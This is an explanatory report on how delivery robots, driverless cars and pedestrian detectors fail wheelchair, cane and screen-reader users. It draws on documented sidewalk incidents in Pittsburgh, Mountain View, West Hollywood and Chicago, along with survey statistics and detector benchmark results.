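# How deployed robots and AI agents fail disabled and atypical users, and how testing could include them

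## Who are the disabled and atypical users, and what counts as failing them?

In 2020 a delivery robot in Mountain View, California, stopped about a foot from the guide dog of Haben Girma, a deaf-blind lawyer, and stayed there. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Girma describes waiting for the robot to back away and then walking around it.

The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, whose small wheeled machines carry food and parcels along pavements, driving themselves with help from remote operators. It is one of several kinds of autonomous system that now deal directly with the public. Driverless taxis carry passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Voice systems answer telephones and take spoken commands. Computer-use agents carry out instructions by reading a computer's screen and clicking or typing. The designers of all these systems have to make assumptions about the people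 who will encounter them, such as how tall a pedestrian is, how long a speaker pauses between words, and whether the person giving an order can see the screen.

An atypical user is a person whose body, movement, speech or way of operating a device differs from what the designers assumed, whether or not that person is disabled. Most of the evidence concerns disabled people, and the word "disabled" has more than one meaning. Canada's national disability survey follows the social model, which treats disability as a relationship between a person's body, daily activities and social participation, with the environment playing a part (Hébert, Kevins and colleagues, *A demographic, employment and income profile of persons with disabilities*, 2024). On that view, a robot that stops a wheelchair user from crossing a road can add to that person's disability, even though their body hasn't changed.

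A bystander is a person affected by a system without having chosen to use it, such as a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot. Assistive technology is equipment or software that helps a disabled person do a task. WHO's *Assistive technology* (2024) lists examples including wheelchairs, white canes, hearing aids, captioning and speech recognition. Some of the people who most need to control a device by voice have speech that the device recognises badly.

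### How many people

No single count covers all atypical users, and the counts for particular groups depend heavily on how a survey puts its questions.

WHO estimates that 80 million people worldwide need a wheelchair and that only 5 to 35 percent of them, depending on the country, have access to one. The Census Bureau report *Americans With Disabilities* (Taylor, 2018) estimates that 5.5 million U.S. adults, or 2.3 percent, used a wheelchair in 2014, and that 18.4 million used a cane, crutches or a walker. Its figures exclude people in nursing homes.

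A later federal survey gives a smaller number. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Travel Patterns of American Adults with Disabilities* (2026) reports that 18.6 million Americans aged five and over had a condition in 2022 that made it difficult to travel outside the home. Of these, 9.4 percent used a manual wheelchair or scooter and 8.8 percent a motorised one, which is at most about 3.4 million people, and fewer if some use both. This figure covers only people who reported difficulty travelling, and someone with a good chair and an accessible bus route may report none, so the smaller number does not show that wheelchair use has fallen.

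A screen reader is software that speaks the content of a screen or sends it to a braille display, and its users usually work by keyboard. Population figures are scarce. Statistics Canada's *Seeing disabilities, 2022* (2025) reports that almost 2.2 million Canadians aged 15 and over had a seeing disability. About 22 percent of them used special device features, software or other adaptations, and 12 percent of that smaller group used a screen reader. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 58,000 people, or 0.2 percent of Canadians in that age range, so a random sample of a thousand would include about two. The estimate leaves out anyone who uses a screen reader for a reason other than sight.

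Taylor found that 4.9 million American adults, or 2.1 percent, had difficulty making their speech understood in 2014, and that about one in eight of them could not do so at all. The more recent 2024 National Health Interview Survey, which the Washington Group on Disability Statistics (2025) used for its report on the United States, covered 32,629 adults. However, its communication question combines understanding others with being understood by them, so the answers can't be used to count people whose speech is hard to follow.

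*Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language*, from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, lists counts by condition. More than 3 million Americans stutter, and about 2 million have aphasia, a loss of the ability to use or understand language that often follows a stroke. About 17.9 million adults reported a voice problem within the past year, but only 9.4 million reported one that lasted a week or longer. Several of these numbers come from 2012 surveys, and adding them together could count some people more than once.

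People within each group differ. A person who stutters may know the next word but be unable to start it, a person with aphasia may speak clearly but be unable to find the word, and a person with dysarthria has slurred, slow or weak speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. Screen-reader users' choice of software varies by region. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the web-accessibility organisation WebAIM, reports 1,780 responses collected in July and August 2026. In North America, 72.5 percent of respondents relied mainly on a program called JAWS, compared with 13.6 percent in Africa and the Middle East, where 83 percent relied mainly on its free rival, NVDA. About 5 percent of all respondents used a screen reader without having a disability, so they were atypical users but not disabled ones. WebAIM did not control its sample, and 58 percent of respondents rated themselves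 advanced, so beginners are probably underrepresented.

The groups also overlap. Hébert and colleagues found that 27 percent of Canadians aged 15 and over had a disability in 2022. Only 29 percent of those with a disability had a single type, while 37 percent had two or three and 34 percent had four or more. Among disabled people aged 75 and over, 47 percent had four or more. In Taylor's figures, more than a quarter of the adults whose speech others found hard to understand also had serious difficulty hearing. So a remedy for one disability may depend on an ability the user lacks because of another, as when a robot's spoken warning helps many blind pedestrians but is useless to Girma.

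### How an autonomous system works

Engineers commonly describe what an autonomous system does as a chain of steps, which fits a car, a pavement robot or a laptop program reasonably well.

1. Sense. Cameras, radar and laser scanners record a vehicle's surroundings. A microphone records speech. A computer-use agent takes in an image of the screen, or the underlying list of its buttons and fields.
2. Interpret. Software turns the raw signal into things with labels, such as a pedestrian, a curb, the word "seven" or a payment button.
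3. Predict. The software estimates what will happen next: where the pedestrian will be in three seconds, whether the speaker has finished, which page a click will open.
4. Plan. The software computes an action that serves the goal within limits that the designers set, such as a minimum distance from people.
5. Act. The wheels turn, the voice replies or the agent clicks.
6. Hand over to a human. When a situation falls outside what the designers allow the system to handle alone, it slows or stops and passes the decision to a remote operator, a passenger or the person at the keyboard.

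Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, describes the middle of the chain in similar terms. It designed its car to "differentiate other road users" and to predict what they may do next. A vehicle repeats the steps many times a second, and an early error carries forward because the car can't plan around a person its sensors missed. Some newer systems merge several steps into one neural network. They still have to do the same jobs, but an outsider has more trouble locating the fault.

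### Four kinds of failure

The system may fail at the first step by not detecting the person. A seated wheelchair user behind a parked car is less visible to a camera than a standing adult would be. A microphone set for ordinary loudness may not pick up a weak voice.

A system can also detect a person but misread them, either by giving them the wrong label or by labeling them correctly and then predicting the wrong behavior. Some people propel a wheelchair backwards with one foot, so a system that predicts movement from the way a person is facing will get their direction wrong. A voice system makes a comparable mistake when it treats the silent block of a person who stutters as the end of a sentence. Engineers usually measure transcription errors in such systems by word error rate, which is roughly the share of words transcribed incorrectly.

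A robot can obstruct someone even when it interprets them correctly, because its plan may still leave it where the person needs to go. Stopping can therefore harm a pedestrian, although it is the natural cautious choice for designers because a stationary robot cannot run into anyone. In Pittsburgh, a Starship robot occupied the curb ramp (the sloped section that lets wheels pass between pavement and road) that Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, needed to leave a busy street.

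Girma's encounter also looks like obstruction, but the robot's outward behaviour is not enough to confirm that. A robot may stop in the same way for a pedestrian it has classified correctly, a dog or a litter bin. Telling these cases apart would require the robot's internal records, which a passer-by does not have.

The remaining failure is a lack of control, where the person cannot operate, monitor or stop the system. Girma also experienced this during the pandemic. She thought no-contact delivery might suit blind customers, but when she tried Starship's app with VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, the two did not work together. Control matters most when a system hands over to a human. If it asks for help through a silent on-screen prompt, the hand-over to a blind user fails.

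These failures are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. More recordings of dysarthric speech may reduce misreading but will not help a screen reader find a stop button. Better pedestrian detection will not get a robot that is instructed to stop whenever a person is near to move off a ramp. How bad a failure is depends on the person as well as the machine. The robot that delayed Girma, who has full mobility, for a few moments could have left a wheelchair user in the same spot with no way past.

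### Users, bystanders and who benefits

Disabled people also gain from these systems, some of them a great deal. The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, follows Ruben Brunt, a 28-year-old with a rare eye disorder who sometimes travels an hour to San Francisco just to ride in a driverless car. He had never been alone in a car before. Claire Stanley, who uses a guide dog, said she had to "battle" to get Uber and Lyft drivers to pick her up. "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no," she said. An essay in Streetsblog USA (2024) also reports that drivers illegally refuse service animals.

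These are individual accounts, and Waymo has a stake in them. Stanley works for the American Council of the Blind, one of several organisations that Waymo consults. Waymo has given money to some of them and has used blind riders' experiences in its publicity. The American Council of the Blind has also published a blind traveller's account of a Waymo trip, which argues for letting the cars operate in Washington, D.C., without a human. The riders' stories therefore cannot show how many blind people benefit, or how often, though none of this is a reason to doubt what the riders felt.

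Price and vehicle design further limit who benefits. The Star reports that Waymo fares average about 30 percent more than those of other ride services, and Sarah Funes, a partially blind rider, said they cost her almost three times as much. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics reports that about a third of Americans aged 18 to 64 with travel-limiting disabilities lived in households with incomes under $25,000 in 2022, and that only a tenth used ride services to cope with their condition. Ride-hailing also remains inaccessible to many wheelchair users, especially those with larger power chairs, according to Streetsblog USA, so they may not gain the independence that these cars give blind passengers.

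Screen-reader users report benefits from AI across a wider range of tasks. In WebAIM's survey, 60 percent commonly used it to describe images and 41 percent to guide them through online tasks.

These people all chose the service, which gives them some control. Waymo lets riders set its app to keep the walk to and from the car short, even if the trip takes longer. When Brunt could not find his car, he pressed a button that made it play a melody and followed the sound. A pedestrian on the same street has no account, no settings and no way to decline. In Mountain View, the city council decided for everyone when it voted on May 5, 2020 to allow Starship's robots. Girma could give up on the app as a customer and order from someone else, but as a pedestrian she could only wait or go around.

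The distinction between user and bystander is less clear when users have little real choice. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a voice system and offers no other means of contact, its customers are users of that system, but they have no more choice about dealing with it than a pedestrian has about encountering the robot.

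## What happens when delivery robots meet disabled pedestrians?

Residents of Pittsburgh's Oakland district could raise concerns about delivery robots at a community meeting in August 2019, but they could not opt out of encountering them. Starship began testing about 25 robots around the University of Pittsburgh that October. By the end of the month, three wheelchair users had reported that a robot had blocked their way.

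### Pittsburgh, 2019

Martines (2019) reports in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* that Alisa Grishman, founder of the advocacy group Access Mob Pittsburgh, got stuck behind a robot that idled in a curb ramp for three traffic light cycles.

*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) describes how a delivery robot blocked the path of co-author Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair. On Monday, October 21, she was crossing Forbes Avenue behind a crowd that hid the far side. She was already in the road when she saw the robot on the opposite curb ramp, and she assumed it would move before she arrived. It stayed "maybe three inches from the edge" as the walk signal ran out. She drove her chair up the raised curb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

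On the same day, Heather Tomko, a graduate student in public health, could not get her wheelchair past a robot stopped in the middle of the pavement, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

Ackerman posted her account on Twitter, and the university paused the tests less than two hours later. On Tuesday, Starship's spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologised. He said the robots should wait behind the ramp, blamed a mapping error at that intersection, and said the company had corrected the map and was reviewing the others. That night, after watching the robot's video, Starship issued a new statement without an apology. *Starship issues new statement about food robots after reviewing footage* (Wolfe, 2019) quotes the company as saying that Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping". Starship also told The Spoon, a food-technology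 news site, that its footage showed her reaching the pavement.

This contradicts Ackerman less than it seems to, because she says she always told people that she got around the robot, and a wheelchair that climbs the curb beside a ramp does pass the robot without stopping. The real disagreement was over the word "trapped". According to Pittsburgh City Paper, she defended the word as describing how she had to change her path. Starship did not claim in either of its later statements that the ramp had been clear.

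Bennett and colleagues report that the robots returned four days after the pause, without a press release. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that the university resumed the tests after Starship adjusted its software, and declared the service operational in January 2020. It is hard to judge how much the adjustment helped. Starship did not answer when Martines asked how many complaints about pavement access it had received, or how it assessed them.

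Robots were standing in curb ramps within weeks of arriving, even though Starship had consulted local groups beforehand. The city had required those meetings before it issued permits, because officials were worried about wheelchair users and blind people in particular. Starship said it had also carried out "positive and thorough" testing with British disability organisations.

### Mountain View, 2020

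Haben Girma encountered a Starship robot about six months after Ackerman published an essay on her own encounter with one. Girma's was more an informal trial than an accident. She was curious how the robots would react to disabled pedestrians, so she overtook one with her guide dog, walked about ten feet ahead, stopped and turned around while a companion filmed.

The robot didn't touch anyone, which is what most engineers would check in this trial. But it then had no next step to take, and a person who can neither see nor hear had no way to find out what it would do. Her article includes no reply from Starship.

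### West Hollywood, 2025

Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, uses crutches for short distances and a mobility scooter for longer ones. On September 12, 2025, he was riding the scooter and tried to overtake a Serve Robotics delivery robot. Landymore's *Delivery Robot Torments Disabled Man* describes Chaney's phone video of the encounter. The robot takes up half the pavement, stops at random, and swerves into his path when he tries to pass. At the end, it cuts across him, drives on for half a second and brakes, and the scooter runs into the back of it.

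Serve largely accepted this. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, a republished Los Angeles Times report, the company says its system for predicting pedestrians' movements and yielding to them instead put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a person nearby and stopped completely, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state", while Chaney was accelerating to get around it. He said his chair had malfunctioned since the collision.

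In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says the robot "backed into me" after the impact. Serve denies that it reversed, according to Soap Central, an entertainment site relaying a local television report. The robot's wheel records, if Serve kept them, would show whether it reversed. Even on Serve's account, the robot cut in front of a man who was trying to overtake it and stopped too close for him to avoid.

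Some viewers accused Chaney of staging the collision to win a lawsuit, which he denied. Serve attributed the obstruction to its own software, which makes the accusation hard to sustain. The company said it would improve the robots' navigation. Chaney had asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, and it pledged to do so, according to *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

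Chaney received death threats and abusive remarks about his disability. A comment siding with the robot drew more than 2,900 likes, though responses on his own TikTok account were mostly kinder. Six years earlier, strangers had told Ackerman that she was "whining" and should come back when she was in hospital. She began to doubt herself and felt unsafe on her own campus. People who see such abuse have a reason not to complain publicly about a blocked ramp, so the number of public complaints is probably a poor guide to the number of incidents.

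### Chicago, 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent reporting comes from Chicago, where Serve and a rival, Coco Robotics, run about 100 robots in a city pilot. A resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to pause it. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reported over 800 signatures, and *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025) reported thousands by December 10, 2025. The most common complaint from signatories was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a pavement or crosswalk. Robertson said the respondents included people who used wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, and that some described collisions. The responses show what kinds of trouble occur but give little evidence of how often, because people who respond to a petition against robots are not a cross-section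 of the city.

Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Daniel La Spata, a Chicago alderman, refused to let delivery robot companies expand in his ward after neighbours and disability advocates objected. On August 31 a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling a pavement. The runner treated it as a joke, but a wheelchair user would have needed a gap through the whole group. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco apologises for the inconvenience and explains that several robots rerouted at once while leaving their station for the day.

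The evidence for 2026 consists of complaints and descriptions of conditions that would block a wheelchair. These reports do not name a disabled pedestrian whose encounter can be checked the way Ackerman's or Chaney's can.

### How a robot comes to be in the way

Like a wheelchair, a delivery robot needs the curb ramp to cross a road. Starship's robots wait at a point set by a stored map, and if that point is a few feet too close to the road, the robot stops on the ramp. Its obstacle sensors probably won't correct the mistake, because an empty ramp looks like open ground. In a passage from her essay reproduced by NCDJ, a disability journalism centre, Ackerman recalls that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians. A robot that stays on the ramp during the walk signal is in the way when people coming from the other side need to get off the road.

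Correcting the map may only move the obstruction. Ackerman doubted that the robot could wait anywhere without getting in someone's way. A robot directly behind the ramp is still in the path of anyone coming up, and a robot to one side takes up part of the pavement.

Whether anyone can get past depends on a few widths. The Spoon reports that Starship's robots are as wide as an average person's shoulders, which is roughly 20 inches. US accessibility standards allow 30 inches for an occupied wheelchair, though many chairs are narrower, and permit a curb ramp as narrow as 36 inches. On those figures, this much room remains:

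| Clear width of ramp or pavement | Space beside a robot at one edge | Space on each side of a robot in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 36 inches | 16 inches | 8 inches |
| 48 inches | 28 inches | 14 inches |
| 60 inches | 40 inches | 20 inches |
| 84 inches | 64 inches | 32 inches |

A 30-inch chair therefore needs at least 50 inches of clear width to pass a robot at the edge and 80 inches to pass one in the middle. A 25-inch chair needs 45 and 70. These widths leave no room for steering. No wheelchair can share a 36-inch ramp with the robot. On a five-foot pavement, either chair can pass the robot only if it has pulled over, so where the robot stops matters as much as its size. Most adults on foot could turn sideways and squeeze through 14 inches. Tomko told Martines that her only option would be to go back and cross somewhere else.

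Anat Caspi, who directs a centre for accessible technology at the University of Washington, told FreightWaves in *Socializing the autonomous robot* that engineers are good at making robots avoid collisions but much less good at making them behave sensibly around people. A rule to stay still while a person is close can cause a deadlock on a narrow pavement, because the robot won't move until the wheelchair user leaves, and the robot is blocking the way. That would fit what Grishman and Girma experienced, although Starship has not said what its software was doing in either case.

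Robots also break down where the pavement is already bad. Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022) reports that researchers studying city pilots warned that a software glitch or a car parked across the pavement could stop a robot. A wheelchair user who reaches the same parked car then has to get around both the car and the robot.

Chaney and the robot may have blocked each other the way two people sometimes do in a corridor, when both step to the same side, then both correct. People usually end this with a glance or a word, or one of them stands still. A robot that predicts a scooter will pass on the left moves right to make room. If the rider has already begun to go right, the robot is now in the way, and by the time it updates its prediction, the rider may have changed sides too. Serve told Inside Edition (*Disabled Man In Mobility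 Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash*, 2025) that the robot had been "attempting to cede the right of way", which is consistent with this explanation, but the company has not published the predictions and movements that would confirm it.

Overtaking gives such errors time to build up. *Delivery Robots*, by the British pedestrian charity Living Streets, gives the usual pavement speed of delivery robots in the UK as up to 4 miles per hour, the same as for powered mobility devices. Suppose a scooter travelling at 4 miles per hour passes a robot travelling at 3 and has to gain ten feet on it to get clear. The pass takes about seven seconds and covers 40 feet, and the pavement has to be wide enough for both throughout. If the robot cuts in and brakes, the scooter travels nearly six feet for every second the rider takes to react.

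A remote operator can only help if they notice the problem in time and understand it. Ackerman had only seconds, but the three light cycles in Grishman's case probably lasted several minutes, long enough for an operator to step in. Perhaps nobody was watching, or perhaps the operator did not realise that a wheelchair user was waiting for the ramp.

An operator can also make things worse. In March 2026 a Coco robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after its operator chose to steer through it. The company said poor light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, according to *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news story reposted by GRASP Lab, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania. The operator also had a limited view.

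### Interviews, field observation and videos

Ramps were being blocked before delivery robots arrived. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 24 people, chiefly about rental bikes and scooters in Seattle and Pittsburgh. They included seven disabled people who regularly encountered such vehicles, seven government workers, and six current or recent employees of the companies, with some overlap. At 11 one night, Lydia (a pseudonym), a wheelchair user in Seattle, watched a man leave his rental bike on the ramp she was about to use. To reach the next ramp, she had to drive into a part of the road where cars had a green light. Blind pedestrians in Seattle risked breaking their canes on fallen bikes.

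Unlike a parked bike, a robot can drive itself off the ramp, but it has no rider to shout at. The study's direct evidence about robots is mostly Ackerman's own account, so the study does not independently confirm what happened to her. It does show that disabled residents already knew the hazard when the robots arrived.

Other researchers have since asked people with mobility disabilities about the robots directly. They interviewed 15 people, 12 of them wheelchair users, over video for 60 to 80 minutes each. They also spoke to eight roboticists, then brought members of both groups together in design workshops. The disabled participants watched a video of one delivery robot, looked at pictures of others and discussed how they would deal with them. Their answers are therefore expectations and don't measure how often robots get in people's way.

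All 15 participants worried about competition for pavement space. Ten described how they would escape a robot that did not make way, for example by backing up, changing their route or going onto the grass. One power-chair user said the wheels sink into the grass after rain. Nine doubted that a robot would steer properly around someone whose mobility aid moves differently from a person on foot. Shown a picture of several robots on one pavement, 14 of the 15 reacted badly. One woman said that if she saw a line of robots near a curb ramp she might stop, even if she had urgent business, so she could lose the trip without any robot touching or strictly blocking her.

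The participants' preferences conflicted on some points. Small robots take up less room, but a wheelchair user may not spot one until it is too close. Several participants wanted a button or voice command that would send a robot off the pavement, but one feared that the robot would not understand his accent. Eighty percent of participants were interested in using delivery robots themselves, though Tomko had pointed out that the robots in Pittsburgh were several feet below the height she could reach from her chair.

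In 2021, researchers spent five days on the Northern Arizona University campus and recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, an average of eight a day, along with 60 interactions of moderate risk. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, reports that the robots were mostly to blame. It also warns that small field studies can't capture exceptional situations, and a wheelchair user stranded below a ramp that a robot is blocking is probably one of these. If wheelchair users were as common among passers-by as they are among American adults, a thousand passers-by would include about 23, and only some of those would arrive while a robot was on the ramp.

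Online videos capture rarer events. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments on them. Its recommendations include helping several parties negotiate a path, explaining a robot's unexpected behaviour to the people around it, and letting a robot signal that it needs help. Chaney and the robot never managed to negotiate a path. The videos can't show how often such events happen, because people post what is odd or funny and not the uneventful passes needed to work out a rate.

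### Collisions per mile, and the blockages nobody counts

The companies describe their safety records as good. After the shelter crash, Coco said its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident "of this kind". A Serve robot had gone through a different shelter two days earlier, and Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, spoke of a "really, really awesome safety record", GRASP Lab reports.

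Coco's claim of a first crash into a bus shelter does not rule out earlier crashes into other things. People have also been hurt. Anthony Jonas, a Chicago resident, needed stitches near his eye after he stumbled into the flag on a robot. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company for Repeatedly Striking* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit over injuries in Arizona.

The companies' better argument concerns cars. In Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), Serve says that two-ton cars make about 90 percent of last-mile deliveries and that replacing them makes streets safer. A car can do far more damage than a small robot that goes no faster than 5 miles per hour, so replacing cars could also make crossing the road safer for disabled people. The safety gain depends on how many robot trips replace a car, rather than a cyclist or an order that nobody would otherwise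 have placed. Chicago's transport department says its pilot is assessing whether robots can replace vehicle trips safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The documented cases give reason to doubt that robots can avoid inconveniencing them.

Collisions per mile cannot show what happens when delivery robots meet disabled pedestrians. The encounters involving Grishman, Ackerman, Tomko and Girma would add nothing to the collision count, and Chaney's would add one. A robot idling in a ramp adds neither miles nor collisions. A company could even improve its figure by making its robots stop sooner and stay stopped for longer, which would block more people on a narrow pavement.

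A more useful rate would divide blockages by road crossings. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 robots each cross 20 roads a day and that one crossing in a thousand leaves a wheelchair user unable to use the ramp. There would be two blockages a day, or about 730 a year, even if no robot ever had a collision. The length of the wait and the distance to the next usable ramp also matter, since a ten-second delay on a pavement is a different harm from being left in the road as the lights change.

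The published figures on these deployments don't include a count of blockages. Chicago's permits require the companies to report injuries, which leaves out anyone who was stuck but unhurt. In December 2025 the city added a category for delivery robots to 311, its non-emergency line. That will produce a count of complaints, but only from people who know about the line and think a call is worthwhile. Bennett and colleagues found that reporting bikes and scooters directly to the companies worked so badly that some cities had moved those reports to 311 too. A Los Angeles official told them that this at least gave the city a record of the complaints.

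The companies are better placed than anyone else to count how often their robots block disabled pedestrians, because the robots carry cameras and track their own position. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reports that Coco will send some of this data, the obstacles its robots find, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Comparing a robot's position log with a map of curb ramps would show how long it had stood in each one, without anyone having to look at footage of passers-by. Finding out whether a person was waiting would require the video, and someone would have to decide how to handle the privacy of everyone else in it.

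## Do self-driving cars recognise people who use wheelchairs and canes?

A delivery robot that overlooks a wheelchair user can block or bump them, but a car can kill them. Pedestrians in wheelchairs already die on the road at a higher rate than others. In a 2015 study reported by MinnPost, John Kraemer, an epidemiologist at Georgetown University, and Connor Benton, a hospital doctor, estimated that collisions killed 528 pedestrians in wheelchairs in the United States between 2006 and 2012, a death rate 36 percent higher than that of other pedestrians. They compared the federal record of fatal crashes with newspaper reports and used the overlap to estimate how many deaths both had missed.

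In 76 percent of these crashes, the driver had not braked, steered or done anything else to avoid the person. Police most often blamed a driver's failure to yield, and in about 15 percent of cases they named the wheelchair's poor visibility as the leading cause. More than half of the deaths happened on busy arterial roads, and Kraemer pointed out that poor pavements and crossings often force wheelchair users into the street. These drivers were all human, and a self-driving car could do much better because its sensors monitor the road continuously. It could also do worse if its software was trained to recognise pedestrians almost entirely from examples of people on foot.

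### How a detector finds a pedestrian

A detector is a neural network that turns an image into a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors also trace the outline of the object inside each box. Engineers train the network on images in which people have already drawn and labelled the boxes, adjusting it until its output comes close to theirs. The software discards every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. A low threshold detects more people but also produces more false alarms, which can make the car brake for shadows and endanger the traffic behind it.

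Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ones people drew. Two boxes match if their overlap is a large enough share of the total area they cover together, often at least 50 percent. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real people that it found. Average precision combines the two by tracking how precision changes as researchers include boxes the detector is less confident about, which finds more people but usually adds more mistakes.

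Suppose the test images contain four wheelchair users and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first two boxes are right, the third surrounds a shopping trolley, the fourth is right and the fifth surrounds a bicycle. Precision is 100 percent for the first two people. When the detector finds the third person, three of its four boxes are right, so precision is 75 percent. It never finds the fourth person, so precision for that person is scored as zero. Average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69, which researchers usually write as 69.

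Most of the scores below are stricter because they average the result over ten definitions of a match, from 50 percent overlap to 95 percent. If a box is the right size but sits a quarter of its width to one side, the overlap is 60 percent. That box passes three of the ten tests and fails seven, although a car would still brake for it. A low score can reflect missed people, loose boxes, false alarms or wrong labels, so a score of 30 does not mean that the detector found 30 percent of the people. The miss rate is more informative for someone crossing the road, but fewer studies report it.

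A car can avoid a person standing in the road just by detecting something solid there, but to avoid someone about to enter the road, it also has to predict their path and speed. Recognising a wheelchair or cane can help with both. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blind pedestrian who takes longer at a crossing because they are exploring it by touch. Another example is a wheelchair user who pushes backwards with one foot. A detector that labels a cane user only as a pedestrian still detects the person, but it leaves out information that could have helped the car predict their movement.

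### X-World and the gap for wheelchair users

Zhang and colleagues, at Boston University, built their test because large public collections of street images contained almost no labelled examples of disabled pedestrians. They added 28 models of wheelchairs and canes to CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research, and animated pedestrians to use them. From forty hours of simulated travel, they collected 72,000 images, seen from a car and from the pavement, containing 224,951 pedestrians. About 8 percent used wheelchairs and 11 percent used canes. As a check, the researchers also labelled 383 real images from 80 internet videos.

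The detector was Mask R-CNN, a standard design from 2017 that traces outlines. It had already learned from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. These are its average precision scores:

| Test images | Training | Ordinary pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | COCO only | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Simulated | COCO and simulation | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
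| Real | COCO only | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Real | COCO and simulation | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| Real | COCO, simulation and real images | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

In the first three rows, the detector had one label for every kind of person, so mistaking a wheelchair user for someone on foot could not lower its score. Average precision falls when the detector misses a person or outlines them badly, but it does not separate these two errors. A wheel or frame in front of someone's legs makes them harder to outline, so some of the gap may reflect people the detector found but outlined poorly.

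Further training on simulated images more than tripled the score for wheelchair users in simulation, but it was still only half the score for ordinary pedestrians. On real images, all of the simulation-trained detector's scores fell sharply, including the one for ordinary pedestrians. The detector had apparently learned the look of CARLA's graphics as well as that of a wheelchair. Adding real images to the training raised the score for wheelchair users to 30.3, their best result on real images with COCO as the starting point. The scores in the last two rows are not strictly comparable with those above them, because the detector also had to identify the kind of pedestrian.

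In simulation, the detector also did worse on wheelchair users whose chairs were of unfamiliar designs, scoring 26 to 30, compared with 37 to 38 for designs it had trained on. It sometimes confused wheelchairs with two-wheeled vehicles. On a road, that mistake could lead the car's prediction step to predict that a wheelchair user will move and turn like a bicycle.

The most quoted result, a near-zero score for canes, is easy to misread. It means that the detector could not trace a thin stick, not that a car would fail to see the person holding it. The cane itself scored below 1 in simulation and never reached 2 on real images. People holding canes scored 69.0 on real images before further training, higher than everyone else. The researchers attribute that high score to internet videos that show a blind person alone in the middle of the picture.

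### What changes when a detector has enough examples

Two years later, *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) did report misses. The team, at Graz University of Technology in Austria, filmed a campus road crossing from the height of a traffic camera. Thirty-four able-bodied volunteers crossed unaided or with wheelchairs, wheeled walkers, crutches or canes. The researchers trained versions of YOLOv5, a fast general-purpose detector, on 8,456 images and tested them on 2,946 others. The training images contained 3,907 labelled instances of wheelchair users.

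For the largest of the standard versions, the results on the test images were as follows.

| Kind of pedestrian | Number in test | Found, right label | Found, wrong label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mobility aid | 3,058 | 89.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Wheelchair | 1,660 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Wheeled walker | 787 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Crutches | 979 | 70.1% | 29.0% | 0.9% |
| Cane | 540 | 64.3% | 34.1% | 1.7% |

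This detector missed about 40 of the 1,660 wheelchair users and about 147 of the 3,058 people on foot. All eight versions that the team trained missed a smaller share of wheelchair users (1.9 to 2.9 percent) than of people on foot (4.8 to 7.1 percent). Two of the versions have identical figures for every kind of pedestrian in the published table, probably because of a copying error, but the other six show the same pattern. The detector gave a third of cane users the wrong label, but it missed fewer than one in fifty of them.

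Some of the advantage comes from how the team labelled the images, which put harder cases into the ordinary pedestrian group. That group included tiny figures on the far pavement and people whose canes or crutches a human annotator could not make out. The comparison supports the claim that this detector did not miss wheelchair users more often than other people, but it is weaker evidence that the detector found them more easily.

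That is still very different from the results in X-World, most likely because of the training data. A wheelchair is large, has a regular shape and looks much the same from day to day, so a detector should have little trouble learning to recognise it, but detectors have lacked examples. Mohr and colleagues found only one driving dataset with wheelchair labels, nuScenes, and its image collection had 35 of them.

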